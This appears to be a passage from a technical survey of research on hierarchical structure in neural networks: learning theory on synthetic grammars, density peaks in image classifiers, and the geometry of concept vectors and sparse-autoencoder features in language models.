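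This result confirms the predicted link between the amount of data and the range of useful context. It doesn't show that the networks found a hierarchy in Shakespeare, because any text whose correlations weaken with distance could produce the same relation. Swapping synonyms would be a more direct test, but in real text someone must first decide which phrases are synonyms.

The original model is also much simpler than language. Its tree is fixed, its rules are equally common and ignore context, and it has no ambiguity. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) lets each symbol generate either two or three others, so a sentence with three levels can have 8 to 27 symbols, and the network has to work out where the groups begin and end. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional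 data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes some rules much more common than others, just as some words are much more common than others in real text. The distribution of rule frequencies then controls how quickly errors fall with more data in classification, but the hierarchy still controls this in next-token prediction.

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) describes an algorithm that explicitly recovers hidden levels. It groups symbol sequences that occur in similar contexts, gives each group a label, and uses those labels as the symbols for the next round. The algorithm needs no class labels because it groups sequences only by their contexts.

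### Comparison with the symmetry account

In both theories, networks learn strong correlations before weak ones, but they learn the levels of the hierarchy in opposite orders. Saxe and colleagues' network learns the broadest categories first, because the distinction between animals and plants has the largest singular value. A network that predicts symbols learns the smallest groups first, because neighbouring symbols have the strongest correlations. The hierarchy in the data, which is all that step 4 of the tracking argument describes, is therefore not enough to predict which order a network will follow.

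The random hierarchy model has discrete symmetries. Exchanging AB for its synonym CD turns one valid input into another of the same class. Treating synonyms as the same is a quotient, as in Ruffini's chain. The trained network takes these quotients in the order that works, starting at the lowest level, which leaves increasingly coarse summaries. But no small step leads from AB to CD, so no generator could build up the exchange continuously.

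The model also shows that a network can develop low-dimensional, hierarchical activity when claim A is false. If n_c and m both equal v and s is 2, the rules use every possible pair, so every sequence of symbols is a valid input. Changing one symbol can also change the class. Deep networks still learn the task from about n_c·m^L examples, and their deeper layers still represent synonyms the same way.

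A network that predicts the next symbol would learn nothing from the same data, because when every sequence is equally likely, earlier symbols give no information about later ones. The hierarchy a network learns therefore depends on the target as well as the input. This is a difficulty for tracking in its original form, because a network that has to reproduce its input must preserve which synonym appeared, while one that predicts a label or a distant symbol can discard that detail.

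Some smooth transformations of an input also leave the target unchanged. Slightly stretching a picture of a dog, for example, does not change what it shows. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) studied small deformations like this alongside synonyms. Image classifiers that responded less to the deformations tended to be more accurate. Convolutional networks learned this invariance during training, but fully connected networks became more sensitive to deformations, so the near-symmetry in the data was not enough to produce invariance in every network.

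Neither learning theory replaces the symmetry account, because neither covers the situations that account was meant to explain, in which pose changes continuously and a network must track a moving input. Each also covers only one kind of hierarchy. The random hierarchy model has no broad classes that divide into narrower ones, and Saxe and colleagues' items have no parts. A film of different animals moving would combine all these features, and no existing theory predicts which would dominate the geometry of a network trained on it.

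Hierarchical data can also fit a simpler rule, which a network might learn instead. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical grammar.

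## Hierarchy in networks trained on images and text

Unlike artificial data, photographs and ordinary text do not come with a known tree. To look for hierarchy in networks trained on them, researchers use a tree made by people. Many use WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones ("owl" to "bird", "bird" to "animal").

Hierarchy can mean two things here. A network has levels across its layers if later layers represent more abstract properties than earlier ones. It has levels within a layer if the layer's activity for a narrow category, such as owls, forms a group inside the group for a broader category, such as birds. Claim C concerns this second kind of hierarchy, which a table of word vectors can also have, although it has no sequence of layers.

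### Neighbours in an image classifier

*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) looked for both kinds in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The fullest account is Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). Its main example is ResNet152, a 152-layer convolutional network, studied using 300 photographs from each of 300 classes.

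The first measurement is the neighbourhood overlap. For each picture, Doimo finds the k = 30 pictures with the most similar activity in a given layer and counts how many belong to the same class. The overlap is the average fraction,

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if picture j is among the neighbours of picture i, and Bᵢⱼ is 1 if they share a class. If 24 of a picture's 30 neighbours share its class, it contributes 0.8. Random neighbours would give 0.003.

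The overlap was still only 0.10 at layer 142 but rose to 0.72 over the next nine layers. Before layer 142, it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of a picture's neighbours, but the next layer alone replaced 45% of them.

Doimo also mapped where the pictures crowd together. The density around a picture is

ρ = k / (N·ω·rᵈ),

where r is the distance to its k-th neighbour, d is the intrinsic dimension and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A peak is a picture with a higher density than its neighbours. If the dip between two peaks is small enough to be a sampling accident, the method merges them. An error in d does not move the peaks, because with k fixed the densest picture is always the one with the smallest r. But a d that is too low makes every dip look shallower, so the method may merge peaks that are really separate.

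| Layer of ResNet152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light and dark pictures |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 145 | Groups such as dogs, arachnids and four-wheeled vehicles begin to separate |
| 148 | Single classes, and groups such as birds or ships |
| 152 | About one per class |

The split between animals and artifacts is very rough. Its adjusted Rand index, a score that is 0 for random groupings and 1 for a perfect match, reached 0.22. Two equal peaks would get that score if about 73% of the pictures in one were of animals and about 73% in the other were of artifacts.

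This sequence runs from broad categories to fine ones, whereas deeper layers in the random hierarchy model represented larger and larger parts. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of hierarchy. During training, ResNet152's output also separated animals from objects before it separated the individual classes, as Saxe and colleagues' theory suggests it would.

The output layer is also hierarchical. Doimo joined its density peaks in order of the density at the saddle point between them. Among the animals, the resulting tree first divides mammals from the rest, then separates groups such as birds, reptiles and insects, and places similar dog breeds together. The comparison with biological taxonomy was made by eye, but the training labels named only the classes, not these groups, so the network must have learned the groups from the images.

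### Other architectures and another goal

Doimo repeated the analysis on other networks, including one that learned to generate pictures without any labels.

| Network | Type | Training goal | Overlap with classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | Classify | 0.37 at the output |
| VGG19 | Convolutional | Classify | 0.80 at the output |
| ResNet152 | Convolutional | Classify | 0.83 at the output |
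| Vision Transformer | Attention | Classify | 0.75 at the output |
| iGPT | Attention | Generate pictures | 0.35 at layer 20, 0 at the end |

In all three convolutional networks, the overlap rose steeply near the output. In the Vision Transformer, it rose more gradually, and density peaks appeared by the middle of the network. This difference may come from how Doimo measured the networks rather than from attention. He used a layer's whole activity for the convolutional networks, but for the Vision Transformer he used only one of the 197 vectors that represent an image, the one used to choose the class.

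The training goal made a larger difference. iGPT grouped pictures of the same class locally in its middle layers, but its density peaks did not correspond to ImageNet's categories. iGPT's task is the closest to tracking among these networks' tasks, so from step 4 of the tracking argument we would expect nested structure there too. iGPT may have nested structure based on properties that ImageNet's labels don't cover. Doimo made no interventions, so the peaks also don't show which groupings the networks use.

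### Animals, mammals and right angles

For text, the best-known claim about nesting concerns the last step of a language model. The model compares a context vector λ with a vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how general and specific concepts are arranged in this space. They first whitened the unembeddings, subtracting the average and rescaling so that the variance is the same in every direction.

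Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by the effect that adding it to the context should have. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. Every animal word must then have the same inner product with the animal vector. They set the vector's length so that this inner product equals the length squared, and they place the origin so that the inner product is zero for non-animal words.

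Three dimensions are enough for an example. Put "dog" at (3, 0, 0), "owl" at (0, 3, 0) and "trout" at (0, 0, 3), and let each be the only word in its category. The animal vector is then (1, 1, 1), because its inner product with each word is 3, its own squared length. The mammal vector is (3, 0, 0) and the bird vector is (0, 3, 0). Two relations follow:

- Mammal minus animal is (2, −1, −1), which is at right angles to the animal vector because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.
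- Bird minus mammal is (−3, 3, 0), which is also at right angles to it.

Adding (1, 1, 1) to the context raises the scores of all three animal words by 3, so the odds of "dog" against "owl" stay the same. If "oak" lies on a fourth axis, its score does not change, and the odds of each animal word against "oak" are multiplied by e³, or about 20.

The vectors for mammal, bird and fish are the corners of a triangle at right angles to the animal vector. Four categories would form a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices, and k categories form one with k − 1 dimensions.

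Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, using the model Gemma-2B. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' inner products with that vector were close to the predicted value on average, and those of random words were close to zero. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's was also nearly perpendicular to the parent's, as the theory predicts. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

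They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the context. This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of −0.06. The second change varied between pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than three. The intervention is not fully independent of the researchers' earlier measurements, because it acts after the last layer and its effect on any two words is an inner product of vectors they had already measured. For the same reason, it cannot show whether earlier layers use the hierarchy.

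### Right angles that come for free

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same patterns appear without a hierarchy. Using Park and colleagues' code, they found similar right angles for made-up categories of unrelated objects and for "joy" and "sadness", which one might expect to point in opposite directions. An untrained unembedding table also gave similar pictures.

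Their explanation begins with a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, and the relations then hold for any categories. For example, a, b and c could be "bleggs", with a as the only "lant". (Their blegg vector is the sum a + b + c, which is not perpendicular to lant minus blegg. Park and colleagues' rule for lengths requires a third of that sum, which makes the two perpendicular.) The three-dimensional example has the same weakness, because its arithmetic would work equally well for unrelated words such as "dog", "teapot" and "Tuesday".

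Gemma-2B represents about 256,000 tokens as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The simplices are even weaker evidence, since any three points not in a line form a triangle, and up to 2,049 points in general position form a simplex in 2,048 dimensions.

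Park and colleagues' controls address part of this objection. The least informative one replaced each parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine far from zero, but meaningless vectors would do that too. If the child and parent vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) is −0.71, because the difference contains the parent with a minus sign.

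A better control shuffled the unembeddings so that each word received another word's vector, and the right angles remained. Every mammal word is also an animal word, whatever vector it has, and this overlap alone makes the difference between the mammal and animal vectors perpendicular to the animal vector.

They then removed the effect of the overlap by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each concept. To see what meaningless vectors would give, suppose a parent has 100 words and its child has 50 of them, all the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors. Using every word gives a cosine of exactly zero. With separate samples of 70 and 35 words, about 24 or 25 words appear in both, and the cosine falls to −0.24. The cosine for the shuffled unembeddings did fall to about −0.2, while the cosine for the real ones stayed near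 zero. The real unembeddings therefore carry information about their words' categories that does not come from shared membership.

The vectors for sibling categories are further evidence that the trained unembeddings reflect WordNet's tree. In the three-dimensional example, the mammal and bird vectors are perpendicular, but in Gemma-2B, siblings had similar vectors, and shuffling removed the similarity. Golechha and colleagues are correct that right angles and simplices are weak evidence by themselves.

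### A tree from word counts

That structure may come from the text's statistics rather than from a need to manipulate concepts separately. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extend Karkada and colleagues' theory of months and years to hierarchies. They assume that the association between two words depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet, and falls as that number grows. In their data, the average association fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps.

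Consider a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Let the association be 1 for a word with itself and halve with every step. The table M of associations then has these eigenvectors among others:

- A pattern with 1 for "plant", "flower" and "tree", −1 for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and 0 for "organism" has eigenvalue 1.5. For "plant", for instance, the sum is 1 + ½ + ½ − ¼ − ⅛ − ⅛ = 1.5.
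- A pattern with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 elsewhere has eigenvalue 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

Word embeddings vary more along directions with larger eigenvalues, so the division between plants and animals is stronger than the finer divisions within each group. Nava and Wyart prove that in any complete binary tree, the leading split at a higher branching point is at least as strong as the one at a lower point. Saxe and colleagues found a similar order in tables of items and properties.

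Nava and Wyart then sampled small trees from WordNet and compared the predicted directions with real ones. Word2vec embeddings and Gemma-2B's unembeddings both matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. Embeddings calculated from the fitted decay curve alone, with no language model, steering or tracking, also reproduced Park and colleagues' nearly perpendicular differences.

This is good evidence that the data's hierarchy is enough to produce the geometry. But the theory applies directly only to word2vec-style embeddings, and the tests left out ambiguous words. Nava and Wyart made no interventions, so their results don't rule out that a model uses the geometry it acquired from word counts.

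### Parents in the middle layers

An unembedding table has one fixed vector per token, so it cannot represent "Babe Ruth", a name that takes several tokens, as a baseball player. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for parent concepts in the intermediate layers of four models. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only facts that the model had already learned.

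For each domain and each level of the tree, the researchers approximated the model's calculation from child to parent with a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the activity at the end of the child's name and o is the parent's activity in a later layer. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector v that should point towards the activity for places in Japan. They trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested the vectors on two whole branches they had held out, Asia and Africa.

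They also intervened to move a place from India to Japan, by subtracting the vector for India from the activity at the place's name and adding the vector for Japan, in every layer. An intervention succeeded if the model then gave Japan a higher probability than India. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Domain | Correct parent identified | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
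| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

Vectors that averaged the children's activity did much worse at interventions, with success rates of 5% to 42%. Being able to identify the parent did not guarantee being able to control it. On the examples that all four models knew, the researchers identified the parents of organisms in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time but could change its answer only 12% of the time. Maps from one domain also often identified parents in another, but interventions across domains mostly failed.

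These interventions affect more of the model's calculation than Park and colleagues' did, and they show that models use information about parents, but not that the groups are nested. Sakata and colleagues fitted each level separately, so the levels can contradict each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the readings were India for the country and Eastern Asia for the region. For "dolphin", they were cetacean at one level and fish at the next. A direct test would change a place's country from India to Japan in the model's representation and then ask the model for the region. If the model stores the country inside the region, the answer should change from Southern to Eastern Asia without a second intervention.

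Sakata and colleagues also report that the parent vectors form similar shapes in all five domains. They compared the vectors' clusters and loops at increasing distances and found an average difference of 1.88 between two domains, compared with 4.87 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text. But the parent vectors had been transformed by a fitted map and averaged, while the nouns' activity came straight from the model, so the processing may explain some of the similarity.

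### Dictionaries that hide the general feature

Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find circular representations of weekdays and months, have particular trouble with hierarchy. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions and may be hard to separate. They suggest using one dictionary entry for "animal" and others for the differences, such as the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal".

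Dictionaries are trained to use few entries, which counts against that suggestion. In the three-dimensional example, the activity for "dog" is (3, 0, 0). A dictionary can represent it as the animal entry plus the difference, (1, 1, 1) + (2, −1, −1), or as a single mammal entry. A common penalty adds up the lengths of the parts, giving 1.73 + 2.45 = 4.18 for the pair and 3 for the single entry. Training therefore favours the single entry, and the animal entry is inactive for dogs.

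This effect is called feature absorption because the specific entry absorbs part of what the general entry would otherwise represent. The activity has not changed, and its inner product with (1, 1, 1) is still 3, but someone who reads the dictionary might conclude that the network does not represent dogs as animals. Absorption is a fault in the analyst's method that can hide a hierarchy present in the network. A larger dictionary may make absorption worse by leaving room for more specific entries.

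An autoencoder built for hierarchy can counter absorption by training a small group of entries to reconstruct the activity as well as possible on its own, before a larger group adds detail. This favors general features in the small group. But the design ranks entries from coarse to fine for any data, so the ranking is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network. A fair test would be to train the same autoencoder on shuffled activity and compare the two versions on how often specific entries are active without their general ones. Showing that the network uses the entries would still require intervening on them.

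Ordinary sparse autoencoders find structure at several scales. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that their features cluster in space far more than they would under random geometry, and that variance is spread unevenly over the directions, most unevenly in the middle layers. But clusters at one scale need not sit inside clusters at a larger one, so this is weaker evidence of hierarchy than a tree would be.

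### The same output from disordered parts

A more general objection is that a network's internal representations may be disordered even when training succeeds. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one piece of information as several disconnected pieces. It is entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other.

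Suppose two networks draw the same butterfly. In one, a single unit sets the width of both wings. In the other, separate units set the widths of the left and right wings, and the left-wing unit also changes the colour of the background. The pictures are identical, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the networks, but increasing the activity of a wing unit can. In the first network, this widens both wings, while increasing the activity of the left-wing unit in the second widens only the left wing and changes the background colour. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between networks that are equivalent on observed data and networks that are equivalent under intervention.

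Kumar and colleagues' proposal is about how networks learn, since the data in both cases could come from the same simple generator. It weakens step 4 of the tracking argument because a network can produce the correct output with many different internal arrangements. The asymmetric trackers weakened step 2 for the same reason. The proposal is a hypothesis about a tendency, so it does not rule out orderly features in particular networks, such as the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which held up in intervention experiments.

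Most of the measurements of hierarchy would not detect a fracture. A linear map that reads "animal" from a network's activity can add up several disconnected pieces and return a single direction. Density peaks depend only on distances between patterns of activity, which can be the same whether one unit or several store the difference between animals and artifacts. Sakata and colleagues' interventions failed across domains, which could reflect a fracture if models store "is a kind of" separately for people and organisms. But the separation could also be sensible, because changing an athlete's sport has little in common with changing an animal's class.
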